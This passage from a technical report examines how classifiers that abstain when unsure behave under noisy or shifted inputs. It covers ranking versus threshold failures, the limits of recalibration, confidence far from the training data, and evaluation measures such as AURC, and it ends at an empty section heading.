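Real inputs rarely share one noise level. Suppose half of the clinic's photographs come from a good camera and half from one with noise 2. A clean input at 0.9 has a 99.9% chance of getting the right label, while a noisy input at 2.0 has only a 72% chance. The noisy input still gets the higher score, because the score depends only on $|x|$.

Raising the threshold now discards good answers and keeps bad ones:

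| Minimum distance from zero | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.368 | 89% | 14.5% |
| 1.0 | 58% | 14.2% |
| 2.0 | 20% | 17.8% |
| 5.6 | 0.7% | 5.1% |

Clean inputs rarely lie beyond the threshold of 2.0, so 94% of the inputs that pass it are noisy. The risk falls to about 5% only when the system answers fewer than 1% of inputs, and nearly all of those come from the bad camera.

A score that took the grain into account would lead to far fewer errors. If the model answered whenever its true chance of being right was at least 95%, it would answer 45% of all inputs and get 0.4% of those wrong. With the score based on $|x|$, 15% of answers are wrong at the same coverage. The photographs contain the information needed to avoid those errors, but this score doesn't use it.

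Something similar may have happened in *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (2026), which used gene activity to predict death from sepsis in patient groups outside the training data. Withholding the least confident predictions did not consistently improve results for the remaining patients. That looks like a ranking failure, but the evidence is indirect because one of the measures of success, the area under the precision-recall curve, also depends on the share of remaining patients who died, which abstention can change.

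### Where the gap to an ideal classifier comes from

Rabanser and Papernot write $\Delta(c)$ for the gap in accuracy, at coverage $c$, between a perfect ranking and a real selective classifier. They bound the gap measured on a test set by five terms:

$$\widehat{\Delta}(c) \le \varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + \varepsilon_{\text{misc}}$$

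With two classes, let $m(x)$ be the true probability of the likelier label and $q(x)$ the true probability that the classifier's own label is right. Let $A$ be the set of inputs it answers, and $A^\star$ the equally large set with the highest values of $q$. The first three terms are then

$$\varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}} = \mathbb{E}[1 - m \mid A], \quad \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} = \mathbb{E}[m - q \mid A], \quad \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} = \mathbb{E}[q \mid A^\star] - \mathbb{E}[q \mid A]$$

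The first is the irreducible error. The second is the error added when a model doesn't always pick the likelier label, for instance because its class of functions is too simple. The third is the accuracy lost by answering the wrong inputs.

The published formula for the second term has the probability of class 1 in place of $m$. That can't be right, because the term would be zero for a classifier that always outputs class 1, even if class 1 has a probability of only 0.1 everywhere, and the bound would fail.

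The fourth term covers random error from using a finite test set, and it is inversely proportional to the square root of the set's size. Rabanser and Papernot derive it from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average is likely to be from its expected value. For 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the bound in their proof is about 1.5 percentage points for each average. The last term covers everything else, mainly imperfect optimisation and distribution shift.

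In the one-number example at noise 1, the gap at 82% coverage is 12 percentage points. The first term is 13 points, and the second and third are zero because the classifier picks the more likely label and ranks the inputs correctly. When half the inputs are clean and half are at noise 2, the ranking term is 15 points at 45% coverage, if the noise level counts as part of the input.

$\Delta(c)$ compares the classifier with the ideal at equal coverage, so none of its terms measures the harm done by the fixed threshold. The threshold can become badly unsuited to the changed inputs while the ranking term stays at zero. One measure in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of geospatial models under shift, also misses this harm. It takes the accuracy on the most confident 90% of predictions, and choosing that 90% afresh from the shifted data amounts to setting a new threshold.

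The terms also overlap. The first two add up to the classifier's selective risk, which is already at least as large as the gap. The bound is therefore more useful as a list of causes to check than as a way to divide the gap among them.

#### Experiments on the separate terms

Rabanser and Papernot varied one cause at a time and measured the gap area, the area between the real curve and the ideal one across all coverages. To study irreducible uncertainty, they used "two moons", a standard artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents, and spread the crescents into each other in four steps. Accuracy at a given coverage fell with each step.

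They also tested Gemma 3, a family of language models from Google, on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The 4-billion-parameter version had a gap area of 0.107 on the whole set, 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the "noisiest" quarter. But they sorted the questions by how well people and language models agreed on them, so the "noisiest" quarter probably includes questions that have clear answers but are hard for models.

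Rabanser and Papernot compared weak and strong models on the same data to study the effect of the model class. On CIFAR-100, the gap area was 0.086 for a small convolutional network and 0.033 for ResNet-18, a larger standard one. On MMLU, increasing Gemma's size from 4 to 12 billion parameters raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 74.5% and cut the gap area from 0.107 to 0.082. They acknowledge that it is hard to attribute the gain to one term, because a bigger model may also rank its answers better.

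To test the effect of shift, the test points in the two-moons dataset were moved and distorted, and image classifiers were tested on corrupted photographs. On the photographs, the gap area grew as the corruption became more severe. These experiments show that shift widens the gap, but they don't isolate it as a separate cause. Noise makes the labels less certain and can also disturb the ranking, so part of its effect comes through the other terms.

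### Why recalibration cannot repair a ranking

Scores are calibrated if the system gets 80% of the inputs scored 0.8 right, and likewise for every other score. Expected calibration error measures how far scores are from calibrated. It is computed by grouping inputs with similar scores, finding the gap between average score and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size.

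The usual fix is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant $T$ before the softmax. If every photograph has noise 1, dividing the $8x$ in the old formula by $T = 5$ gives the correct value, $1.6x$. The system can then keep its 95% rule, which now corresponds to a distance of 1.84. Recalibrating on data with the same noise therefore completely fixes the threshold failure.

Temperature scaling can't fix the ranking failure. The photographs with noise 2 need $T = 17$ and the clean ones need $T = 1$. If the clinic uses $T = 17$ for all of them, the noisy input at 2.0 correctly scores 72%, but the clean one at 0.9 drops to 60% and still ranks lower. Any other adjustment that keeps the order has the same limitation, because if $\phi$ is strictly increasing, then $\phi(s_1) > \phi(s_2)$ exactly when $s_1 > s_2$. The top 45% of inputs by the old score are therefore also the top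 45% by the new one and contain the same errors. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes the same invariance for language models.

A repair has to change how the score ranks inputs. When half of the inputs are noisy, a prediction based on $x$ alone has an 88% chance of being right at 0.9 but only an 81% chance at 2.0, because clean inputs rarely reach 2.0. The score should therefore be higher at 0.9 than at 2.0, which means it can't always increase with $|x|$.

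The 88% would be a perfectly calibrated score for inputs at 0.9, but it averages a 99.9% chance of being right on clean inputs and a 60% chance on noisy ones. *Beyond calibration* (2022) calls the error from such averaging "grouping loss" and gives examples of accurate, calibrated classifiers where it is high. To separate the two groups, the system would also need to look at the grain.

#### What happens in trained networks

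Rabanser and Papernot compared softmax response, temperature scaling and ensembles on CIFAR-100. Each ensemble averages the outputs of five separately trained networks, so an input on which the networks disagree gets a lower score. Each cell gives the gap area followed by the expected calibration error, both from Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*. Lower is better for both.

| Network | Softmax response | With temperature scaling | Ensemble of five |
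|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.086 / 0.142 | 0.085 / 0.008 | 0.065 / 0.019 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.033 / 0.052 | 0.033 / 0.045 | 0.026 / 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | 0.031 / 0.066 | 0.032 / 0.050 | 0.026 / 0.030 |

For the small network, temperature scaling removed nearly all of the calibration error but barely changed the gap. The ensemble was slightly worse calibrated than the rescaled network but had a much smaller gap. Part of the gap's reduction may come from more accurate predicted labels, since averaging networks changes their answers as well as their scores.

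The gap areas in the temperature-scaling column differ slightly from those for softmax response because temperature scaling can change the order of inputs when there are three or more classes. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with logits of (−2, −3, −3) for one input and (0, −0.1, −3) for another. At $T = 1$, the largest softmax values are 0.576 and 0.512. At $T = 3$, they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second input now ranks higher. The first input's top label loses more probability because two labels are tied for second, and raising the temperature increases the probability of both. Such swaps had little effect on the gap in these tests.

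More flexible recalibration methods can reorder inputs more freely, but the new order is not always better. Rabanser's thesis recommends vector scaling, which adjusts each class's logits separately, to improve the ranking. The later version of the paper advises against it, citing experiments by Le-Coz and colleagues in which vector scaling made the ranking worse.

*Calibrated Abstention for Reliable TCR–pMHC Binding Prediction under Epitope Shift* (2026), a study of which immune-cell receptors bind to which protein fragments, also reports that calibration improved under a real shift without much change in ranking. On fragments held out from training, temperature scaling cut the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.068 but barely changed how well the model ranked binding pairs above non-binding ones. Abstention depends on a related but different ranking, which puts right answers above wrong ones.

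Researchers can detect a poor ranking without knowing its cause. Rabanser and Papernot trained a small second network to predict, from the classifier's internal features, whether each answer was wrong. On CIFAR-100, its advantage over softmax response grew markedly during training, with or without temperature scaling, but it gained almost nothing over an ensemble. The features evidently contained information about errors that the softmax score did not use. But the second network learned from clean images, so this result doesn't establish that it would recognise errors caused by noise.

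### What the one-number example leaves out

Most noise in a photograph points in directions that don't affect the label. For a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the pixel values, *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) relates the chance of a changed label to the spread of the noise along the weight vector, compared with the input's distance from the boundary. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Independent noise of 0.1 in each value moves the image by about 5.5 in total, but typically by only about 0.1 towards or away from the boundary. Noise that looks severe to a person may therefore be small in the direction that affects the label. The noise levels of 1, 2 and 5 in the example are multiples of the distance between a class centre and the boundary, so they don't correspond to any particular amount of visible grain.

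A deep network also builds its own features, and noise can erase these instead of shifting them at random. Suppose a blurred lens shrinks every $x$ to a fifth of its clean value and adds no randomness. The inputs keep their order, and the system would still make only 2.3% errors if it answered everything. But few inputs now reach the 0.368 threshold, and coverage falls from 90% to under 5%. The threshold now fails in the opposite direction, and the dermatologist receives thousands of photographs that the system could have labelled.

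Some image networks behave more like this. In *KS(conf)* (2018), weak Gaussian noise had little effect on the confidence scores of several networks, but the usual peak of very high scores began to disappear as the noise grew. In the one-number example, by contrast, strong noise makes very high scores more common. The *KS(conf)* experiment recorded only scores, so it doesn't show whether the scores fell enough to match the errors.

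If noise wipes out the features entirely, the last layer's output depends only on its constant terms, which are the same for every input, so every photograph gets the same label and score. With two classes, a difference of zero between the constants gives a score of 50%, and the system abstains on every photograph. A difference of 3 gives 95.3%, which passes the clinic's threshold, so the system answers every time. Inputs very far from the training data can also produce unusually large features, which push the scores up again.

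## Do networks become more or less confident far from their training data?

Researchers have found both outcomes. One group proved that confidence climbs towards 100% as an input moves away from the training data. Another found that outputs usually drift towards a constant prediction, which is often quite uncertain. Both results hold because the groups moved inputs away from the training data in different ways.

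### Scaling an input

Most image networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes on its input if it is positive and outputs 0 otherwise, so each unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the whole network reduces to a single affine function, which multiplies the input by fixed weights and adds a constant. The points where units switch divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. In region $l$, the logits are

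$$f(x) = V^l x + a^l$$

where each row of $V^l$ holds the weights for one class. Convolutions, pooling and connections that skip layers all fit this description.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, examined what happens when an input $x$ is multiplied by an ever larger number $\alpha$. Their theorem requires that no region has two identical rows in $V^l$. For almost every $x$ there is then a class $k$ with

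$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(\alpha x)}} = 1$$

The proof follows the points $\alpha x$ along a straight line out from zero as $\alpha$ grows. The regions are convex, so the line can't re-enter one it has left, and because there are finitely many, it must eventually stay in one. In that last region, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha \langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$, where $v_k$ is the row for class $k$. The gap between the logit with the largest slope $\langle v_k, x\rangle$ and every other logit keeps growing with $\alpha$, so the softmax value of that class tends to 1. "Almost every" excludes inputs for which two classes tie for the largest slope.

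Suppose one of the clinic's photographs is already in its last region, with logits of $0.6\alpha$ for mole, $0.4\alpha + 1$ for melanoma and $0.1\alpha + 1$ for keratosis.

| $\alpha$ | Top label | Score | Score at temperature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | melanoma | 46% | 36% |
| 10 | mole | 72% | 44% |
| 20 | mole | 95% | 58% |
| 80 | mole | over 99.9% | 95% |

Multiplying the input adds no information about the lesion, yet the system switches from abstaining to answering, and its top label changes along the way. Temperature scaling only delays this, and Hein and colleagues point out that neither it nor a reject option will catch these inputs.

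The condition that no two rows are identical excludes very few cases. It would fail if every unit in some layer switched off along the line, which would make the output constant, but Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine identical rows in a normally trained network whose output isn't constant.

Other architectures can behave differently. Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network, whose units respond only near stored points, gives all classes nearly equal scores far from those points. But a smooth activation function does not necessarily help. GELU, common in transformers, is nearly flat for very negative inputs and grows for positive ones. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained 15 small GELU networks to reproduce $x^2$, and the output of 14 of them grew without limit as the input moved far from zero in either direction. Units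 with positive input weights drove the growth on one side, and units with negative weights on the other. These networks predicted numbers rather than classes, but logits that grew this way would affect softmax as in the theorem, unless the logits of the leading classes grew at the same rate.

Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a fixed average and spread, largely cancels the effect of multiplying the input by a constant. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that one such layer keeps the expected output bounded however far the input is from the training data. The proof covers infinitely wide networks trained to convergence on squared error. A bounded output can still be overconfident, because with two classes a gap of 5 between the logits gives a score of 99.3%.

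*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) attributes the overconfidence to using a single set of weights, which ignores uncertainty about the right weights. Averaging over plausible weights helps, but *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) points out that with two classes the score may still converge to a constant that is below 100% but not 50%. If that constant is above the threshold, the system still answers.

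### Pixel values have limits

As Hein and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem does not directly describe noisy images. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so an image cannot be scaled up without limit.

They tested how much of the effect remains within those limits. They multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until ordinarily trained networks classified them with 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. When they forced the pixel values back into the permitted range, the networks still had more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of the images for every dataset. If the original values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a factor of 8.1 pushes about 88% of them to full brightness, which looks more like severe overexposure than grain.

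Hein and colleagues also tested noise without this scaling. They shuffled the pixels of training images or drew random values, then smoothed the result and stretched its contrast. The last column of the table uses the threshold that 95% of clean test images pass.

| Training data | Mean score, clean images | Mean score, noise | Noise images above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.991 | 0.463 | 0% |
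| SVHN | 0.980 | 0.720 | 32.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.825 | 81.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.614 | 92.8% |

Average confidence fell on all four datasets, so moving away from the training data does not always raise it. But it fell far enough for reliable abstention only on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 network would have labelled about four in five of these images, although they showed no object.

Hein and colleagues then searched for small changes to each noise image that raised the network's confidence, altering each pixel value by at most 0.3. Mean confidence reached 1.000 on all four datasets. Noise images that get very high confidence therefore exist within the pixel limits, even though randomly generated noise often doesn't produce them.

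### Reversion to a constant

If a network had to give the same output for every input, the best it could do would be

$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, call this the optimal constant solution. For cross-entropy, it equals the label frequencies in the training data. If 70% of the clinic's training photographs show moles, 20% melanomas and 10% keratoses, the best output without seeing the photograph is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. For squared error, it is the average target. Their hypothesis is that when inputs have many dimensions, as images do, outputs tend to move towards this constant as inputs become less familiar.

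They trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews. Some of the shifts were artificial, such as added noise or blur. Others occurred naturally: sketches replaced photographs, clip art replaced product pictures, and skin images came from patients in other countries.

Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. Their score was the average probability the classifier gave to the correct source, which is 0.5 when the two sets look the same and 1 when the classifier separates them perfectly. They measured how far the networks' outputs were from the constant using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ, or squared distance for networks trained on squared error. The outputs generally moved closer to the constant as test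 sets became less familiar.

Some networks predicted an average and a spread instead of class probabilities. Their predicted spread grew on unfamiliar inputs, as the hypothesis implies, so the effect was not simply that all outputs shrank to zero.

The result for reviews is weaker evidence. To make the shift larger, Kang and colleagues kept only the new reviews that the network had misclassified. Networks usually give lower scores to inputs they misclassify, even familiar ones, so this selection alone could have moved the average towards the constant.

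Averages can also hide the cases that matter most for abstention. With ten equally common classes, the constant is 0.1 for each class, and a fully confident output has a KL divergence of $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ from it. If 95% of the inputs revert completely and 5% produce fully confident outputs, the average divergence is only 0.12, which looks like almost complete reversion. A system that abstains below a confidence threshold would answer only the confident 5%, and it might get nearly all of them wrong.

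#### Shrinking features

Kang and colleagues attribute reversion to unfamiliar inputs having less effect on each successive layer of the network. Each layer multiplies its incoming features by a weight matrix and adds constants called biases. After training, the weights respond mainly to a few combinations of features that are common in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs produce features that match these combinations less well, so the product of weights and features shrinks from layer to layer, until the biases determine most of the output.

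Kang and colleagues checked these steps on rotated MNIST digits and noisy CIFAR-10 photographs. In the later layers, the product shrank as the rotation or noise increased, and a smaller share of the features lay in the directions to which the weights respond most. They also calculated what the output would be if the features reaching a late layer were zero, and it closely matched the optimal constant. They found similar patterns in a larger network trained on ImageNet, and in smaller networks with and without normalisation.

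Their mathematical analysis explains part of this for simplified ReLU networks with two classes. It shows that deep, wide networks can give very small outputs when features fall outside a narrow set of directions, and that the final bias depends only on the labels of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. The bias matches the label frequencies only if those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

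#### Where the pattern fails

Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. When they altered MNIST digits to mislead a classifier, the features grew and the outputs moved away from the constant. They suggest the alterations aligned the features more closely with the network's weights.

The other exception involved ordinary noise. Kang and colleagues tested a network trained to estimate age from photographs of faces. Its predictions reverted towards the constant when they blurred the photographs, but not when they added impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values. With impulse noise, the features grew and the predictions moved away from the constant, towards higher ages. Kang and colleagues are not sure why, but suspect that the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

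### When reversion leads to abstention

Once the network's outputs have completely reverted, every input's softmax response score is the frequency of the most common training label. With a threshold of 0.80, the clinic's system would send every photograph to the dermatologist if 70% of the training labels were "mole", and would label every lesion "mole" if 90% were.

If the other 10% are melanomas, the system would miss all of them, although only one answer in ten would be wrong. Chow's rule would even produce the same answers if the photographs contained no information, the mix of patients stayed the same and the penalty for abstaining were a fifth of the penalty for any error. For the clinic, however, a missed melanoma is far worse than an unnecessary referral, so the low error rate is not reassuring.

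A designer can choose the training objective so that the best constant prediction leads the network to abstain. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the reward for each possible action, which was +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If a label has probability $p$, its expected reward is $p - 4(1-p) = 5p - 4$, which is higher than the reward for abstaining only when $p$ exceeds 0.8. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are equally common, the best constant prediction is −3.5 for each label and 0 for abstaining, so a network that reverts to it will abstain.

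In tests on four image datasets, these networks abstained more often as the inputs became less familiar, and they earned higher rewards than ordinary classifiers on those inputs. But the ordinary classifiers always chose the most probable label, with no threshold for abstaining. The comparison therefore shows that the choice of constant matters, but it doesn't show that predicting rewards works better than softmax response with a threshold set on clean data. Predicting rewards also wouldn't solve the clinic's problem with 90% moles, because the best constant reward for "mole" would be $5 \times 0.9 - 4 = 0.5$, which is higher than the 0 for abstaining.

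The losses of other trained selectors imply different constant outputs, although Kang and colleagues did not test these methods. In Deep Gamblers, the payoff is smaller than the number of classes. If the classes are equally common, a blind bet loses money on average, so the best constant output is to put everything on "abstain". In SelectiveNet, a constant selection score has no effect on selective risk, because it gives every image the same weight, and any constant at or above the target coverage avoids the coverage penalty. Reversion to a constant therefore gives no reason to expect SelectiveNet's selection head to abstain.

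### Strength and match

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, provide a way to reconcile the two results. They separate the last layer's features into their strength and their direction. With biases included, the logit of class $k$ becomes

$$\text{logit}_k = b_k + s\, m_k$$

where $b_k$ is the bias, $s$ is the overall strength of the features and $m_k$ measures how well their direction matches the weights for class $k$. If $s$ falls to zero, only the biases remain. If $s$ grows without limit while the direction stays the same, the best-matching class gets a probability close to 1.

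The following invented example has three classes and no biases.

| Input | Strength | Match with mole, melanoma, keratosis | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a mole | 4 | 1.00, −0.50, −0.50 | 99.5% |
| Same pattern, half as strong | 2 | 1.00, −0.50, −0.50 | 91% |
| Same pattern, a quarter as strong | 1 | 1.00, −0.50, −0.50 | 69% |
| Unusual mixture of patterns | 4 | 0.54, 0.45, −1.00 | 59% |
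| Same mixture, ten times as strong | 40 | 0.54, 0.45, −1.00 | 97% |

Noise that weakens the learned patterns lowers the score, but when the patterns are at half strength, the score is still well above the clinic's threshold, so a tendency to revert does not guarantee that the system will abstain in time.

Convolutional filters respond most strongly to the patterns they have learned. Pearce and colleagues found that unfamiliar images tended to produce weaker features or unusual combinations of features, both of which usually lower the score. Multiplying an input, however, roughly multiplies its features, which raises the score. They argue that simple diagrams of points on a plane are misleading because the diagrams contain no patterns for a network to detect, and the most obvious way to create an outlier in them is to magnify an input. The same is true of the clinic's one-number example,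 in which strong noise made very high scores more common.

Both effects can occur in one of the simplified networks that Kang and colleagues analysed. Without biases, a ReLU network satisfies $f(\alpha x) = \alpha f(x)$ for any positive $\alpha$. An unfamiliar input may give a very small output, but multiplying the input by a large enough number makes the output large, unless it was exactly zero. Kang and colleagues excluded this case by limiting the size of the inputs in their analysis.

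Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of network. They expect outputs to diverge in regression networks without normalisation, and to converge when a softmax, normalisation or high-dimensional inputs limit the outputs. This division is not much help for abstention, because softmax values cannot exceed 1 but a value near 1 is already the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues proved occurs. Kang and colleagues also found reversion in networks without normalisation. The kind of change made to the input explains more of the difference.

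### What to expect from different changes

The table below applies this explanation to networks without special training for noise. The last column separates what researchers have proved or observed from this report's inferences.

| Change to the input | Expected effect on confidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling without limit | Rises towards 100% in ReLU networks | Proved by Hein and colleagues |
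| Overexposure | May rise at first, then depends on which patterns survive | Inferred from the theorem and the pixel limits |
| Blur or noise that weakens learned patterns | Moves towards the label frequencies | Observed by Kang and colleagues |
| Noise that resembles a learned pattern | May stay high or rise | Inferred from the age-estimation results |
| Alterations designed to mislead the network | Often rises | Observed by Hein and colleagues and by Kang and colleagues |
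| Unfamiliar object with familiar features | May stay high | Observed by Pearce and colleagues |

Grain from the clinic's failing camera could lower the network's confidence score by hiding the border of a lesion, or raise it by resembling the rough texture that the network associates with keratoses. The effect depends on what the network learned from sharp photographs, so a person cannot predict it from how bad the picture looks.

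A network may reject noise more easily than a meaningful but unfamiliar image. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) attributes this, in a network trained on digits, to noise sharing fewer features with digits than characters from other alphabets do. By contrast, *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) warns that detectors relying only on familiar features consistently miss anomalies made of new features that the network does not capture. A lesion with the familiar features of a mole and an unfamiliar abnormality could therefore still score highly as a mole.

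Pearce and colleagues estimated how much such overlap contributes to the problem. They trained networks on five image datasets and tested each against the other four. On average, a familiar image had an 88.4% chance of ranking as more certain than an unfamiliar one. They attributed 4.2 percentage points of the shortfall from 100% to unfamiliar inputs landing in high-confidence regions that a better score could have identified. They attributed the other 7.4 points to unfamiliar images whose last-layer features overlapped with those of training images. If two images have the same features, any score calculated from those features will also be the same.

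## How is abstention tested under noise?

It is hard to tell from a grainy picture whether the network's confidence will rise or fall, so the clinic has to measure it before the camera fails. For this it needs sharp photographs with known diagnoses that played no part in training the network or setting the threshold. The test then has four steps:

1. Freeze the network, and set the threshold on a separate batch of clean photographs.
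2. Run the sharp test photographs through the system.
3. Add grain to the same photographs at the lowest severity and run them again. Repeat this at each higher severity.
4. After each run, record coverage, selective risk, mean confidence and the accuracy the network would have if it answered everything.

Any one of these numbers can look normal while the system fails. In the one-number example, accuracy and mean confidence are both 97.7% on clean inputs. At noise 5, accuracy falls to 58%, but mean confidence rises to 98.7%. The severity levels tested also need to be close together, because abstention in that example rises and then falls. A test that went straight from clean inputs to noise 2.7 would find no change in abstention.

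### ImageNet-C and the severity ladder

Many tests take their severity steps from ImageNet-C, a corrupted version of ImageNet's validation images. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption at five severities each. The types are three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four weather effects such as fog and snow, and four digital effects such as low contrast and JPEG compression. The paper also introduced a smaller version, CIFAR-10-C, made in the same way.

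They score a network on each corruption type $c$ by adding up its error rates $E_{s,c}$ over the five severities and dividing by the same total for AlexNet, an image network from 2012:

$$\text{corruption error}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

ResNet-50, a later network, averages 76.7% of AlexNet's error over the 15 corruption types. On clean images its error rate is 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, or about 55% of AlexNet's error, so its advantage is smaller under corruption. The measure is designed for networks that answer every image, so an abstention test can use the same images but needs its own measures.

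Severity 5 is more disruptive for some corruptions than for others. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that fog often hides the object more than a change in brightness does, so they divide a network's errors by AlexNet's. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) defines two corruptions as overlapping when networks' robustness to one correlates with their robustness to the other. An average over several similar kinds of blur may therefore count one weakness several times, so it is safer to report each corruption separately.

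Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the ImageNet-C corruptions and ask researchers who do so to disclose it, because the benchmark is meant to measure how networks perform on corruptions that were not in their training data. The same rule has to apply to the threshold in an abstention test, because setting it on foggy images gives the system information about fog before the test.

### Fixed threshold and whole curve

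Results at the deployed threshold and the risk-coverage curve can each mislead on their own. A deployed system has one threshold, so the results at that threshold describe what will happen to patients. The curve shows what other thresholds would achieve on the same noisy inputs.

If blur shrinks every confidence score $x$ equally, the risk-coverage curve stays exactly as it was on clean inputs, but coverage at the fixed threshold falls sharply. A researcher who plotted only the curve would miss this drop and report that the blur did no harm.

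Conversely, two clinics can have similar results at a fixed threshold but respond differently to a stricter one, which only the curve shows. With the minimum distance set to zero, a clinic whose photographs all have noise 1 has 82% coverage and 13% selective risk, while a clinic where half the photographs are clean and half have noise 2 has 89% coverage and 14.5% selective risk. If both raise the minimum distance to 2.0, coverage falls to about 20% in each, but selective risk falls to 1.9% in the first clinic and rises to 17.8% in the second.

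Plotting the risk-coverage curve means trying every threshold on the noisy data, which the clinic can't do until it has such data. It can then restore 80% coverage without any diagnoses, by moving the threshold until 80% of recent photographs pass. To restore a chosen selective risk, it needs correct diagnoses for a sample of those photographs. A paper that reports "risk at 80% coverage" at every noise severity has therefore reset the threshold each time, even if it doesn't mention this.

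### The area under the curve

A full test produces a curve for every corruption and severity, so researchers often reduce each curve to the area under it, abbreviated AURC. Sort the $n$ inputs from the highest score to the lowest, and let $R_k$ be the error rate among the first $k$. Then

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} R_k$$

This is the average selective risk over all coverages, and lower is better. For the clinic's original ten photographs it is 0.116, compared with 0.065 for a perfect ranking of the same answers.

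AURC gives great weight to a few confident mistakes. When an error moves up from place $j+1$ to place $j$, only $R_j$ changes, and the area grows by $1/(nj)$. With ten photographs, moving an error from second place to first adds 0.1, while moving it from tenth to ninth adds 0.011. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) trace this to selective risk, which divides the errors by the number of answered inputs. Selective risk is the right measure for a patient whose photograph the system has already accepted, but they argue that it is unsuitable for averaging over thresholds.

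They propose dividing by all the inputs instead, which gives the chance that any incoming photograph ends in an undetected error. They call this generalized risk, and the area under its curve AUGRC. If $a$ is the accuracy with no abstention and $q$ is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, then

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-q)\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

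The first term measures the harm from bad ranking, and the second would remain even if the ranking were perfect.

Which score is better can depend on which of the two areas is used. Suppose two scores rank the same ten photographs, three of which the network gets wrong. Score A puts the wrong answers in places 1, 9 and 10, and score B puts them in places 5, 6 and 7.

| Measure | Score A | Score B |
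|---|---|---|
| Right–wrong pairs in the wrong order, out of 21 | 7 | 9 |
| AURC | 0.324 | 0.197 |
| AUGRC | 0.115 | 0.135 |
| Selective risk at 40% coverage | 25% | 0% |
| Selective risk at 80% coverage | 12.5% | 37.5% |

AURC favours B and AUGRC favours A. A clinic that lets the system answer 80% of photographs should choose A, and one that lets it answer 40% should choose B. A clinic can't learn this from either area, because both average over coverages it will never use. Traub and colleagues suggest computing the area over only the relevant part of the curve in such cases.

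AURC and AUGRC also disagree in practice. When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. On CIFAR-10, AURC rated Deep Gamblers below a rival that was less accurate and had a worse confidence ranking. Deep Gamblers made 446 errors, and a few confident ones on ambiguous or mislabeled images were enough to put it behind.

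#### Separating accuracy from ranking

Noise lowers accuracy, which raises AURC even if the score ranks inputs as well as before. An older remedy subtracts the AURC of a perfect ranking to get the "excess" AURC, but this doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy. If a score ranks inputs at random, its AURC equals the error rate, and its excess AURC in a large sample is $-a \ln a$, where $a$ is accuracy. That is 0.095 at 90% accuracy and 0.250 at 70%, so noise can appear to have made the ranking much worse even though it was random at both accuracies.

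Rabanser and Papernot point out that their gap area is the same quantity as excess AURC, so the growth they found in the gap on corrupted photographs may partly reflect lower accuracy. The quantity $q$, known as the AUROC for failures, avoids this problem because it is 0.5 for a random score at any accuracy. Traub and colleagues object that it does not reflect how good the classifier is, but the four-step test records accuracy separately. None of these measures, including the gap, detects a pure threshold failure.

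### Controls

A drop in coverage under noise has several possible causes, and a test needs controls to tell them apart.

#### The same items at every severity

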